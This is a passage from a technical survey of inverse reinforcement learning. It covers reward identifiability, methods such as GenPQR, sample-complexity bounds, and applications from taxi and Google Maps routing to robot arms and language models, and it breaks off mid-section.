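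Another proposal is to treat biases as a sensible use of limited thinking time, so that people count as rational given their resources. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice, and object that it equates human goals with those of evolution.

None of these replies refutes the theorem, because each one restricts the possible planners before any data is considered. An observer who has seen a person choose in tasks with known rewards has evidence about how that person plans, and needs to assume only that the person plans the same way in other tasks. This assumption is much weaker than optimality, but the observer cannot verify it from a recording of the new task.

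### Several demonstrators with declared limits

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) have the observer specify an upper limit $\epsilon$ on each demonstrator's loss compared with the best policy, instead of using a probability model of mistakes. A reward is feasible if every demonstrator stays within its limit. To give the limits a fixed scale, the rewards are non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, and the losses are discounted averages per step.

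In the route example, suppose only the first route has a true reward, so the driver loses 0.2. If the limit on this loss is 0.2, the first route's reward minus the second's can lie anywhere from −0.25 to 1. Adding a second driver, who takes the first route on 90 per cent of days and has a limit of 0.1, narrows the range to between −0.11 and 1. To choose one reward function, Kim and colleagues maximise the difference between the demonstrators' average reward and that of a poor baseline policy. With a random baseline, this correctly gives a reward of 1 for the first route and 0 for the second.

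All the constraints are linear, so a linear program can find the reward in a finite MDP. Kim and colleagues prove that the feasible rewards come close to those that make the truly optimal policy optimal under either of two conditions. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small limit. The second doesn't require a good demonstrator, but every seriously wrong reward must push at least one demonstrator over its limit. The declared limits have to be close to the actual losses, because a limit that is too low can exclude the true reward and one that is too high excludes very little.

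#### Portals and arithmetic tools

In the first experiment, agents travelled across a 20×20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. Each demonstrator used the portals it knew and otherwise took the best route on foot. In one of the two set-ups, the twentieth demonstrator knew every portal and was therefore optimal. Kim and colleagues measured how much the truly optimal policy loses under the recovered reward, and compared their method with maximum-entropy IRL:

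| What the demonstrators know | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $k$-th knows $k$ portals | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knew a different portal, none behaved well, but together they covered all the shortcuts. The maximum-entropy method gives high rewards to whatever is frequent in the pooled data, and most of the data showed demonstrators walking past portals. Their errors were systematic, and an exponential model handles systematic errors worst. A constant reward would get a perfect score of 0, so the measure is informative here only because the rule for choosing a reward favours rewards that separate the demonstrators from the baseline.

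The second experiment trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to evaluate chains of calls to five arithmetic tools. Each of the five demonstrators could use one tool and made dummy calls for the rest. The learned model preferred the optimal answer to a nearly correct one in 64 per cent of cases with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent a constant reward would get.

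In both experiments, the researchers knew what each demonstrator could do. Real people's limits are usually unknown, so Kim and colleagues suggest assuming generous limits at first and tightening them while checking performance on validation data. The observer therefore needs some other way to recognise good behaviour.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

An observer without transition probabilities or a simulator still has recordings of the state, action and next state at each step. The Bellman equation uses the transition probabilities only to average the value of the next state, and a regression on the recorded next states can estimate that average without estimating the probabilities. This doesn't work for actions that nobody in the recordings took under similar conditions.

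*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* turns this idea into a method called GenPQR. It assumes an expert who chooses exponentially, so the policy determines the reward only up to shaping. To select one reward, the observer specifies what some reference policy $\mu$ earns on average in each state, $g(s)$. The known zero from the discussion of randomising experts is the case $g(s) = 0$. If $\mu$ always takes the same action, such as "do nothing", that action is the anchor. The method then has four steps:

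1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, and take the logarithm $\hat u(s,a)$ of each predicted probability.
2. Set $\hat Q = 0$. For each recorded step, compute the target
$$y = \hat u(s,a) - g(s) + \gamma \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s')\, \hat Q(s',a')$$
3. Fit a new $\hat Q$ by regressing the targets on the states and actions, and repeat with the new $\hat Q$ until it settles.
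4. Compute the reward
$$\hat r(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s)\, \hat Q(s,a') + g(s)$$

This works because $\log \pi$ is itself a reward that reproduces the policy. The regressions calculate the shaping term that makes this reward satisfy the observer's condition. The driver makes a single choice per trip, so the logarithms are enough and no regression is needed. If the second route has a reward of 0, the first has a reward of $\ln 0.8 - \ln 0.2 = 1.39$.

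A few regressions may not be enough when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Each round multiplies the error from the starting estimate by $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ it takes 22 rounds to reduce that error to a tenth.

#### What the anchor decides

Suppose a machine is either new or worn. Keeping it leaves it worn at the next step, and replacing it makes it new. The operator replaces a new machine 20 per cent of the time and a worn one 50 per cent of the time, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Two anchors give these rewards:

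| Anchor | New, keep | New, replace | Worn, keep | Worn, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping earns 0 | 0 | −0.96 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Replacing earns 0 | 2.21 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |

Both rows reproduce the operator's behaviour exactly, but they differ in which action has the higher immediate reward when the machine is worn. The anchor has to come from knowledge of the task. As long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same, the anchor does not affect comparisons between policies, and $\log \pi$ alone is enough to make them. The anchor matters if the observer wants to predict what the operator would do with a machine that wears out more slowly.

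#### Errors and experiments

The paper's error bound separates errors in the classifier from errors in the regressions. The bound grows when the expert rarely takes the actions that the reference policy needs. It also grows when any action is very unlikely, because a small error in a tiny probability causes a large error in its logarithm. A nearly perfect expert is therefore difficult for this method, although it is the ideal case for Ng and Russell's algorithms.

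The experiments used a simulated environment with continuous states and an anchor action whose true reward was 0. They compared GenPQR with an earlier method, DeepPQR, which learns its anchor values only from recorded uses of the anchor action. Both received the same estimate of the policy. The table gives the mean squared error of the rewards over 100 runs:

| Trajectories | Anchor's share of actions | DeepPQR | GenPQR |
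|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage over DeepPQR is large when the anchor action is rare and small when it is common. With 40 possible actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

GenPQR can also take its condition from a second dataset that records states and outcomes but not actions, as hospital records might. The average outcome in a state then gives $g(s)$. With 20 actions and 5,000 additional trajectories from such a dataset, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 using the anchor alone. These results show that the estimation works when the condition is correct, but they don't cover a wrong anchor or an expert whose errors follow another pattern.

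### Neural-network rewards and current practice

Maximum-entropy IRL also works when the reward is a neural network rather than a weighted sum of features. The gradient of the reward with respect to the network's parameters then replaces the feature totals. Guided cost learning (2016) and adversarial IRL (2018) applied this to simulated robots with continuous movements, as Gleave and Toyer recount. Both train a policy alongside the reward. Adversarial IRL does so by training a network to distinguish the expert's steps from the policy's. It recovers the reward only under strong conditions, such as deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state. The comparison of GenPQR with DeepPQR used adversarial IRL to estimate the policy and discarded its reward.

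*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, lists maximum-entropy, adversarial and model-free methods as the scalable approaches in IRL. Rawat and Rust see promise in combining model-free learning with the two-step estimators of econometrics, which include GenPQR. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps. Researchers fitted a route-preference reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

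## How many demonstrations are needed, and what they leave out

The Google Maps model learned from 110 million trips, but most observers have a few dozen or a few hundred recordings. Replacing the expert's policy with recordings introduces three sources of error. The recordings miss some states. They contain too few visits to other states to show how often the expert takes each action there. An observer without a model of the environment also has to estimate the transition probabilities from data.

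### States that no recording visits

Suppose 1 per cent of an expert's demonstrations pass through a certain state, such as a patch of ice on a road. If the demonstrations are independent, the probability that 100 of them all miss the ice is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. To see it at least once with 95 per cent probability, the observer needs 299 demonstrations, the smallest $N$ for which $0.99^N$ is below 0.05.

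Seeing every state that the expert ever visits takes more. If there are $S$ such states and each appears in at least a share $p$ of the demonstrations, Lazzati and Metelli bound the probability of missing any of them by $S(1-p)^N$. It follows that

$$N \ge \frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{S}{\delta}$$

demonstrations are enough with probability $1-\delta$. For 100 states, $p$ = 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, that is about 760. With ten times as many states it rises only to about 990, but if the rarest state appears in one demonstration in a thousand, it rises to 7,600.

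In practice the observer doesn't know $p$, but can estimate what is missing by setting some recordings aside. If 3 of 100 held-out recordings enter a state that the remaining recordings never visit, roughly 3 per cent of future runs will do so too.

How much a missed state matters depends on what the observer wants. If total rewards lie between 0 and 10, an agent that copies the expert until it reaches the ice and then does as badly as possible loses at most 0.1 on average. The loss can be larger if the learned policy reaches the ice more often than the expert did. An observer who wants to know what the expert values on ice learns nothing about that from demonstrations that never reach it.

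If the expert avoids a state, that state won't appear in the recordings, however many are collected. In the three-cell corridor, suppose every recording starts in cell 2 and the expert steps right. The recordings show its choice in cells 2 and 3, but cell 1 never appears. If the expert would step right there too, the rewards must satisfy $10R_1 \le R_2 + 9R_3$. If it would step left and stay in cell 1, they must satisfy the reverse inequality. The recordings don't show which inequality holds, so they can't determine the feasible reward set, even though there are only three states and the dynamics are known.

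*Offline Inverse RL* (2024) proposes two other targets for a fixed dataset, a subset and a superset of the feasible set, which Lazzati and colleagues describe as the tightest that can be learned. In the corridor, the subset contains the rewards that fit whichever step the expert would take in cell 1, such as (0.9, 0, 1), which makes both steps equally good there. The superset contains every reward that fits at least one of the two steps. It includes the expert's own reward, (0, 0, 1), but also (0.95, 0, 1), which would keep an agent in cell 1 forever. The subset leaves out the expert's reward, so an observer who accepts only rewards that are certain to fit would reject it.

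### Few visits and estimated dynamics

If an expert never randomises, one visit to a state shows which action it chooses there, but a randomising expert has to be observed more often. Suppose it takes the first of two actions 80 per cent of the time. Under the exponential model, the two actions then differ in value by 1.39. After $n$ visits, the estimate of that difference has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{0.16n}$. If only 1 per cent of demonstrations reach the state, 1,000 demonstrations give about ten visits and a standard error of 0.79. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 625 visits, or about 62,500 demonstrations.

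Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) point out in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an optimal expert takes only optimal actions, so an observer who wants only the feasible set needs to know which actions the expert ever takes in each state, not how often. But if the expert takes an action 10 per cent of the time in some state, there is a 0.35 probability that the observer won't see it in ten visits to that state, and the observer would then allow for the possibility that the action is inferior.

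Errors in the estimated dynamics can distort the inferred reward even when the observer reads the expert's behavior correctly. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives the example of a person who recommends the path to a carrot over the path to a treasure. The person may prefer the treasure but know that it is very hard to reach. An observer who thinks both paths are easy would infer that the person prefers the carrot.

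Lindner and colleagues also show how such errors carry over. For every reward that truly fits, the estimated feasible set contains one that differs from it, for a given state and action, by at most

$$A(s,a)\,\bigl|\pi(a \mid s) - \hat\pi(a \mid s)\bigr| + \sum_{s'} V(s')\,\bigl|P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\bigr|$$

where hats mark estimates, $V$ is the value of the next state and $A$ is the amount by which an action falls short of the best one. Both can be as large as the number of remaining steps times the largest reward. With 20 steps left and rewards between 0 and 1, errors in the transition probabilities that add up to 0.1 can shift the reward by 2, which is twice the largest reward possible.

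Rewards that depend only on the state are even more sensitive to estimation error. In an example based on one by Metelli and colleagues, the expert's action leads to a state $s_+$ with probability 0.51 and otherwise to $s_-$, while the alternative leads to each with probability 0.5. A reward $R(s)$ fits the expert's choice only if $R(s_+) \geq R(s_-)$. If the observer estimates the probability as 0.49 instead of 0.51, the inequality reverses. The reward that assigns 1 to $s_+$ and −1 to $s_-$ then differs by at least 1 from every reward that fits the estimate. If the reward could also depend on the action, adding 0.02 for the expert's action would make it fit. Telling 0.51 from 0.5 with reasonable confidence takes about 10,000 samples.

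If an expert always takes the same action in a given state, its demonstrations also contain no data on where the other actions lead. The optimality inequalities compare the expert's action with those alternatives, so the observer needs a simulator or data from someone who behaves differently.

### Known, queried and recorded experts

Much of the theory on sample sizes concerns finite state spaces. This includes the case that Ng and Russell's three settings leave out, where the state space is finite and the observer has only demonstrations. The results answer different questions because they make different assumptions about how much the observer knows about the expert.

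Komanduru and Honorio assume that the observer knows the policy in every state and estimates only the transition probabilities. They look for a single reward that makes the policy optimal under the true probabilities. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, their method succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$ from

$$m \ge \frac{64\,\bigl(1+\gamma(n-1)\bigr)^2}{\alpha\,\beta^2\,(1-\gamma)^4}\,\ln\frac{4nk}{\delta}$$

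samples. Here $\beta$ is the smallest gap between the expert's action and any other under some reward whose absolute values sum to 1, and $\alpha$ is a lower limit on the probability of reaching any given state from the start in one step. They summarise the growth as $n^2\log(nk)$, which leaves out $\alpha$. The probabilities of reaching the $n$ states add up to 1, so $\alpha$ is at most $1/n$ and the full formula grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of states.

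For one of their test problems, with five states, five actions, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\beta \approx 0.0032$, the formula gives at least 710 million samples at 95 per cent confidence. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9 with the same $\beta$ would multiply this by about 70,000. If $\beta$ is zero, no finite number is enough, because gaps of zero allow no estimation error.

An observer who doesn't know $\beta$ can check the recovered reward afterwards, because every true gap is at least $1 - \varepsilon\|\hat R\|_1$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the coefficients of the gaps and $\|\hat R\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute recovered rewards. For the corridor reward (−0.1, 0, 1) that sum is 1.1, so every true gap is positive if no error exceeds 0.9. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) later proved a minimum number of trajectories.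 With two actions and recordings that start equally often in each state, an observer needs at least on the order of $n \log n$ trajectories to identify a reward from a finite list of candidates.

Lindner and colleagues let the observer query the expert. In the easier version, the observer also has a simulator and can request a next state and an expert action for any state it names. In the harder version it has to travel to a state before it can ask. Their algorithm for that case, AceIRL, repeats four steps:

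1. Compute an exploration policy that heads for the regions where the reward is most uncertain.
2. Follow it for several episodes and record the transitions and the expert's recommended actions.
3. Update the estimates and the uncertainty about each reward.
4. Stop when the uncertainty, measured by its effect on total reward from the start, is small enough.

In the worst case, AceIRL needs about as many samples as uniform sampling with a simulator. In simulations, it did significantly better than simpler exploration strategies.

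Metelli and colleagues also give the observer a simulator and an expert it can query in any state. They first prove their bounds for a known policy, then extend them in an appendix to a policy estimated from queries. Their estimate makes all actions equally likely in any state without data, which is harmless because their algorithm samples every state. The same convention would exclude the expert's true reward if it were applied to the corridor recordings that never show cell 1.

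*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2023) covers the case where the data has already been recorded and the observer can't collect more. One policy moves through the environment, and the expert supplies an action in each state it reaches. If that policy is the expert's own, the data consists of ordinary demonstrations.

The table gives the order of each bound for $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps, accuracy $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, leaving out constants and most logarithms.

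| Result | What the observer has of the expert | Source of the dynamics | What it estimates | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komanduru and Honorio | Full policy | Sampled trajectories | One reward that fits | $S^2 \log(SA)/\beta^2$, for fixed $\alpha$ |
| Lindner and colleagues | Answers to queries | Simulator or exploration | The feasible set, judged by total reward | $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ |
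| Metelli and colleagues | Full policy or answers to queries | Simulator | The feasible set, judged by each single reward | $H^3SA\,(S + \log\frac{1}{\delta})/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Zhao and colleagues | Recordings | The same recordings | The feasible set, judged where a chosen policy goes | $H^4S^2C^*/\varepsilon^2$ |

*Offline Inverse RL* reports that the last bound contains a measure of coverage, $C^*$. This is usually defined as the largest ratio of how often the chosen policy takes an action in a state to how often the policy behind the data does. A policy that always drives onto the ice, which 1 per cent of recordings reach, has a $C^*$ of at least 100. If the chosen policy reaches a state that the recorded policy never reaches, $C^*$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

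Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is "not much harder than standard RL" in a certain sense. Their algorithm borrows pessimism from reinforcement learning on fixed datasets, setting the estimated reward low wherever data are scarce. Suppose the estimated reward is never higher than the true one, and the two give nearly the same total for some good policy. An agent that optimises the estimated reward then collects at least nearly that total, and at least as much under the true reward. Scarce data can therefore make the agent too cautious, but won't cause it to seek out states missing from the data.

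### The whole set or one good policy

The bounds of Lindner and colleagues and of Metelli and colleagues differ partly because they define $\varepsilon$ differently. Lindner and colleagues use it for the error in the total reward over an episode, while Metelli and colleagues use it for the error in the reward of a single step. Metelli and colleagues show that single-step errors of $\varepsilon$ can reduce the total reward by an amount of order $H\varepsilon$. Requiring accuracy $\varepsilon$ in total reward therefore multiplies their bound by $H^2$, which gives $H^5$, as in the bound of Lindner and colleagues. The remaining difference is the extra factor of $S$.

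That factor arises because the estimate must be accurate for every reward in the set at once. The formula for these rewards contains the expected value of the next state, $\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, and each choice of $V$ gives a different reward. For one fixed $V$, it is enough to average $V$ over the sampled next states. Suppose an action leads to any of 10,000 states with equal probability and the observer draws 1,000 samples. If $V$ lies between 0 and 1, the estimated average has a standard error of at most 0.016. But the samples show at most 1,000 of the 10,000 states. For the particular $V$ that equals 1 in every unseen state and 0 elsewhere, the estimate is 0 and the true value is at least 0.9. An observer who wants accurate estimates for every $V$ therefore has to learn the whole distribution of next states. Metelli and colleagues explain that the earlier analyses avoided this requirement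 by comparing the sets through a reference pair of rewards instead of through the worst case.

Zhao and colleagues find another weakness in the criterion used by Lindner and colleagues. It gives too little weight to errors in the estimated transitions, so an estimate can score perfectly even when its reward set is far from the true one. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) repeats the objection and calls it a major issue.

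The lower bound by Metelli and colleagues shows the effect of the factor of $S$ in a large space. With episodes of 20 steps, dynamics that don't change over time, an accuracy of 0.1 and 97 per cent confidence, some problems require at least 53,000 samples for a 5×5 grid with four actions. For the 128×128 grid, the figure is 17 billion. The sample bound for their algorithm grows at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, but has a much larger constant. Its guarantee for the 5×5 grid takes effect only at about 11 billion samples, so the true requirement could be anywhere between 53,000 and 11 billion.

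A bound on performance avoids most of this. The observer wants one policy that does nearly as well as the expert from the starting state, and states that are hard to reach have little effect on that comparison. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the observer needs only the expert's average total for each feature, so Abbeel and Ng's bound doesn't depend on the number of states. But the feasible set contains rewards that send an agent to any corner of a grid, so an error anywhere makes some of them wrong. The result by Lazzati and colleagues on large state spaces implies that describing rewards and transitions by features doesn't remove this difficulty.

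Even when the observer knows the set of possible rewards exactly, further demonstrations in the same environment cannot narrow it down. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this for entropy-regularised experts by choosing the environments in which the expert demonstrates. A robotics laboratory can easily change an object's mass or friction, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. The paper gives algorithms that select from a fixed list of such variations, and bounds the number of demonstrations needed to learn a reward that transfers.

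### Fast rates without a coverage assumption

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour study an observer who knows the dynamics but has only $n$ recordings of the expert. The state and action spaces can be finite or continuous. The reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features. They model the expert as maximising this reward plus an entropy bonus with weight $\tau$, as in maximum causal entropy IRL. The method chooses the feature weights that minimise the gap between the best achievable return and the recorded expert's return, counting the entropy bonus.

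The theorem assumes that the features are bounded and that any change in the weights changes the behaviour. For a large enough $n$, the squared error in the weights and the excess Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence then both shrink in proportion to $1/n$ with high probability. The excess KL divergence measures how much worse the learned policy predicts the expert's trajectories than the best policy in the model does. Earlier theory gave it a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, with a factor that grew with the square of the episode length.

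The improvement comes from the shape of the loss function. The recordings enter only through the average feature totals, so sampling error tilts the loss slightly without changing its curvature. A tilt of size $t$ moves the minimum by an amount proportional to $t$, but raises the true loss there only in proportion to $t^2$. With $n$ recordings, $t$ is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the true loss rises by an amount of order $1/n$.

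For the driver who takes the tree-lined route on 80 per cent of days, with one feature and $\tau = 1$, the large-sample formula gives an average excess KL divergence of $1/(2n)$, or 0.005 after 100 trips. The weight is 1.39, and the typical error in its estimate after those trips is 0.25, the same as the posterior standard deviation from Bayesian IRL. The fast rate applies to the squared error, so halving the error in the weight takes four times as many trips.

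#### What replaces coverage

The theorem does not require the expert to visit every state, but it guarantees accurate weights only to the extent that they affect behaviour. A driver who takes the first route on 99 per cent of days has a weight of 4.6, and the typical error in estimating it from 100 trips is about 1.0. The predictions of this driver's behaviour are still as accurate as those for the other driver, because changing the weight from 4.6 to 5.6 changes the choice probabilities by less than one percentage point.

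Rare events still affect the minimum sample size. With probability 0.37, the 100 recordings contain no trip by the second route, and the estimated weight then rises to the limit the observer has set. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring more data when the curvature of the loss is small. For this driver at 95 per cent confidence, the minimum is about 300 trips multiplied by an unspecified constant, and 300 is almost the same as the number of trips needed to see the patch of ice.

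Abbeel and Ng's bound doesn't need a coverage assumption either, and it guarantees good performance under any reward that the features can express. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a guarantee of this kind. Their bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, if the observer lowers the entropy weight at the same rate, but it doesn't require the learned policy to reproduce the expert's trajectories.

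Their lower bound shows that no method can improve on the $1/n$ rate for the weights, apart from logarithmic factors, when transitions are deterministic and the expert fits the model. Random transitions add noise because luck changes the recorded feature totals as much as the expert's choices do. Fitting the action probabilities by maximum likelihood would avoid that noise but make the problem nonconvex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any practical algorithm achieves the best rate in that case. If the expert doesn't fit the model, the divergence approaches that of the best policy in the model, which may still be far from the expert.

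#### Comparison with copying the expert

Behavioural cloning trains a policy on the recorded actions by supervised learning, without knowing the dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra that gives it the same rate, $d/n$, when $d$ features describe the policy instead of the reward. The better choice depends on whether the reward or the policy is simpler. On Abbeel and Ng's grid the reward was simpler, which favoured IRL. Cloning would be the better choice for an expert who follows a simple rule for reasons that the chosen reward features cannot express.

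The two methods can differ more over long episodes. When actions are continuous, small copying errors can take the agent to states where it makes larger ones. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie showed in 2025 that for a broad class of cloning methods, this error can grow exponentially with episode length in the worst case. IRL avoids this growth if the features can express the true reward, because the observer uses the dynamics to work out where a policy leads. The comparison assumes that the observer is given the exact dynamics. The theorem doesn't cover an observer who has to estimate them from the same recordings, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report no experiments that would show how much of IRL's advantage remains in that case.

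## Why most real problems supply only demonstrations, and the exceptions

Few observers know the expert's policy in every state, although knowing it would let them check a reward far more thoroughly than recordings do. In the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell say the trajectory algorithm deals with "the more realistic case". Arora and Doshi go further and say that acquiring the complete policy is "usually infeasible". The applications in their survey involve helicopter pilots, sailors, pedestrians and video game players, none of whom could write down what they would do in every situation, and a foraging bee cannot describe its policy at all. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) introduces IRL as working from a policy or from demonstrations of one, but its formal definition mentions only demonstrations.

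The argument that the third setting is the most practical depends on two further premises that are only partly true: that recordings are easy to obtain, and that real states are continuous or too numerous to list.

### What the setting costs

Recordings cost little to collect when people produce them anyway, as drivers do when they use a navigation app. Otherwise they can be expensive. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) says it is often costly to obtain demonstrations together with an environment in which the observer can try out policies. Even free recordings need cleaning, and the researchers in the taxi study described below discarded about 30 per cent of the trips.

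The third setting requires the least information about the expert, but Ng and Russell's version still needs a simulator and a solver. Most algorithms that learn from demonstrations solve a reinforcement learning problem at every fitting step, as the Google researchers point out, whereas a single linear program is enough for a known policy and a small, finite set of states. The program by Kamoutsi and colleagues avoids that inner problem, so learning from demonstrations doesn't inherently require solving it. The weaker guarantee is harder to avoid, because more computation cannot make up for states missing from the demonstrations.

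The setting with only demonstrations is therefore "most practical" in the sense that demonstrations are the data observers most often have. They can still be hard to use, and the reward inferred from them isn't necessarily the most trustworthy.

### Routes on a road network

The best-known large-scale applications to human behaviour concern route choice. A taxi's position is continuous, but Ziebart and colleagues matched each GPS trace to a map and treated every road segment as one state. The network around Pittsburgh then had just over 300,000 states and 900,000 actions, where an action is a move from one segment to the next. This problem has a finite state space and supplies only demonstrations, a combination that Ng and Russell's three settings omit. Treating each segment as one state discards the car's exact speed and its position in the lane, which matter little for choosing a route,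 though they matter a great deal for merging onto a freeway.

The recordings came from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks and covered more than 100,000 miles, or about 13,000 trips. Each destination gives a slightly different MDP, with the destination as an absorbing state, but Ziebart and colleagues assumed that one reward applies to all of them. The reward had 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They fitted the feature weights on a fifth of the usable trips, about 1,850, and tested them on the other 7,403. For each test trip, they gave the model the origin and destination and compared the route it predicted with the driver's.

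| Model | Average share of the distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Exponential choice at each junction | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum-entropy IRL did best, but choosing the fastest route already matched 72 per cent of the distance. Nearly half of the trips still differed from the model's route by more than a tenth of their length. The test measures how well the model predicts drivers' routes, but does not show whether its weights match what the drivers cared about.

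The 1,850 trips were enough because there were few features. All roads of the same type share a weight, so a street that no taxi used still gets a reward. The weights are easy to interpret. If they are scaled so that the penalty for a mile of interstate equals the time it takes to drive it at 65 miles per hour, each additional road segment adds a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds, which discourages routes made of many short streets.

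#### Google Maps

The Google Maps study has the same structure on a network of 200 million states. Its 110 million training trips came from two weeks of navigation data. The researchers could fit a separate reward for each link between road segments, with a penalty on the rewards' absolute values like the one in Ng and Russell's finite program. The next table compares different forms of reward on driving trips in nine metropolitan areas. All rows except the first use maximum-entropy IRL. A route counts as correct only if it matches the driver's exactly, and a lower negative log-likelihood means the model gave the recorded routes a higher probability.

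| Reward | Routes exactly right | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | – |
| Weighted road features | 45.2% | 4.4 |
| Neural network | 45.4% | 3.7 |
| One reward per link | 49.2% | 26.7 |
| Neural network plus one reward per link | 50.1% | 2.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the rewards for individual links, which are possible only because the links can be listed. But used alone, these rewards gave very low probabilities to many of the routes people took. With the combined reward, three probabilistic algorithms differed by less than half a percentage point in accuracy, so the form of the reward mattered much more than the choice among these algorithms.

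The reported gain of 16 per cent for driving is relative, as the worldwide share of exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent. For mopeds and scooters, which the study covered only in some regions, it rose from 44.8 to 55.6 per cent. Training the global model took 1.4 GPU-years, even after the researchers divided the world into regions and compressed the graph. They also shortened the computationally demanding part of the calculation by treating a traveller's choices as random for the first ten steps and assuming the best route after that. This variant was the most accurate in their tests and trained 70 per cent faster than standard maximum-entropy IRL.

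The result is usable because it stores a reward instead of a policy. The best turn depends on the destination, so a table of policies for 200 million destinations and about 360 million links would have roughly $7 \times 10^{16}$ entries. The reward takes only one number per link, and a fast graph search then finds the best route for each request.

Those numbers don't all reflect preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model corrected this with a large positive reward on that segment. The correction helps an engineer who needs good routes, but a researcher who wants to know what drivers value would have to separate such corrections from real preferences. The researchers acknowledge that noisy and suboptimal trips also affect the reward. The reward may also be distorted because the trips came from people using active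 navigation, some of whom were presumably following the app's own suggestions.

### Cars and robot arms

Controlling a car, unlike choosing its route, belongs to the third setting, because position, speed and the movements of other vehicles are continuous and the experts are human drivers. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) gives the usual reason for using IRL here, that rewards for complex driving tasks are hard to define by hand.

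*TreeIRL* (2025), from the self-driving company Motional, uses its learned reward only to choose from a short list of trajectories, instead of to guide a search through all possible movements. A tree search first finds a set of safe candidates, and a neural network trained by IRL then selects the most human-like one. An error in the reward should lead to an awkward manoeuvre more often than a dangerous one, provided the search has excluded the dangerous ones.

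Motional tested the planner in large-scale simulations and on more than 500 miles of roads in and around Las Vegas. Motional reports that the planner balanced safety, progress, comfort and human-likeness better overall than the others it compared. The road test shows that the method runs in real traffic, but 500 miles is about 0.5% of the distance in the taxi recordings and far too little to measure the rate of rare accidents. The results also don't show that the network recovered what drivers want, because the search contributes much of the behaviour.

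*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) uses far fewer recordings to teach a Franka robot arm to put a mug on a plate. The demonstrations are 15 episodes, 1,802 steps in total, in which an operator steered the arm by keyboard. The mug and the plate each start at a random position on the table, which gives four starting coordinates. Halving each coordinate's range gives 16 combinations, so 15 recordings cannot cover them all, and the method has to generalise to starting positions that are not in the demonstrations.

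This is the third setting without a ready-made simulator. As the paper's title indicates, the method instead learns a model of the world while the robot operates. The same experiment shows why inferring a reward is useful. The set-up could not track objects automatically, so an operator had to enter rewards by keyboard while training RLPD, an ordinary reinforcement learning method.

### Trained models as known policies

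The observer has the complete policy when the expert is a program that the observer can run. This includes a trained neural network, even though nobody wrote its behaviour down and its designers may not know what it will do in a given state.

A language model is an extreme case. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The dynamics are known exactly, because each transition appends the chosen token to the text. The policy is also known exactly, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token in any context. There are too many states to list, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ texts of 100 tokens. The model therefore fits Ng and Russell's second setting, except that its policy is stochastic.

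Whether an observer knows the policy or has only demonstrations depends more on access than on the kind of expert. Customers who can see only the text a company's model produces can query the model in any state, but they have to estimate its probabilities from repeated samples. An observer who has only saved conversations must work from demonstrations.

#### Reading a reward from token probabilities

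Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, derive a reward from a language model without any further training. A model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the exponential formula. Li, Xu and colleagues treat the logit as the Q-value of an entropy-regularised expert. Subtracting the value of the next state then leaves the immediate reward:

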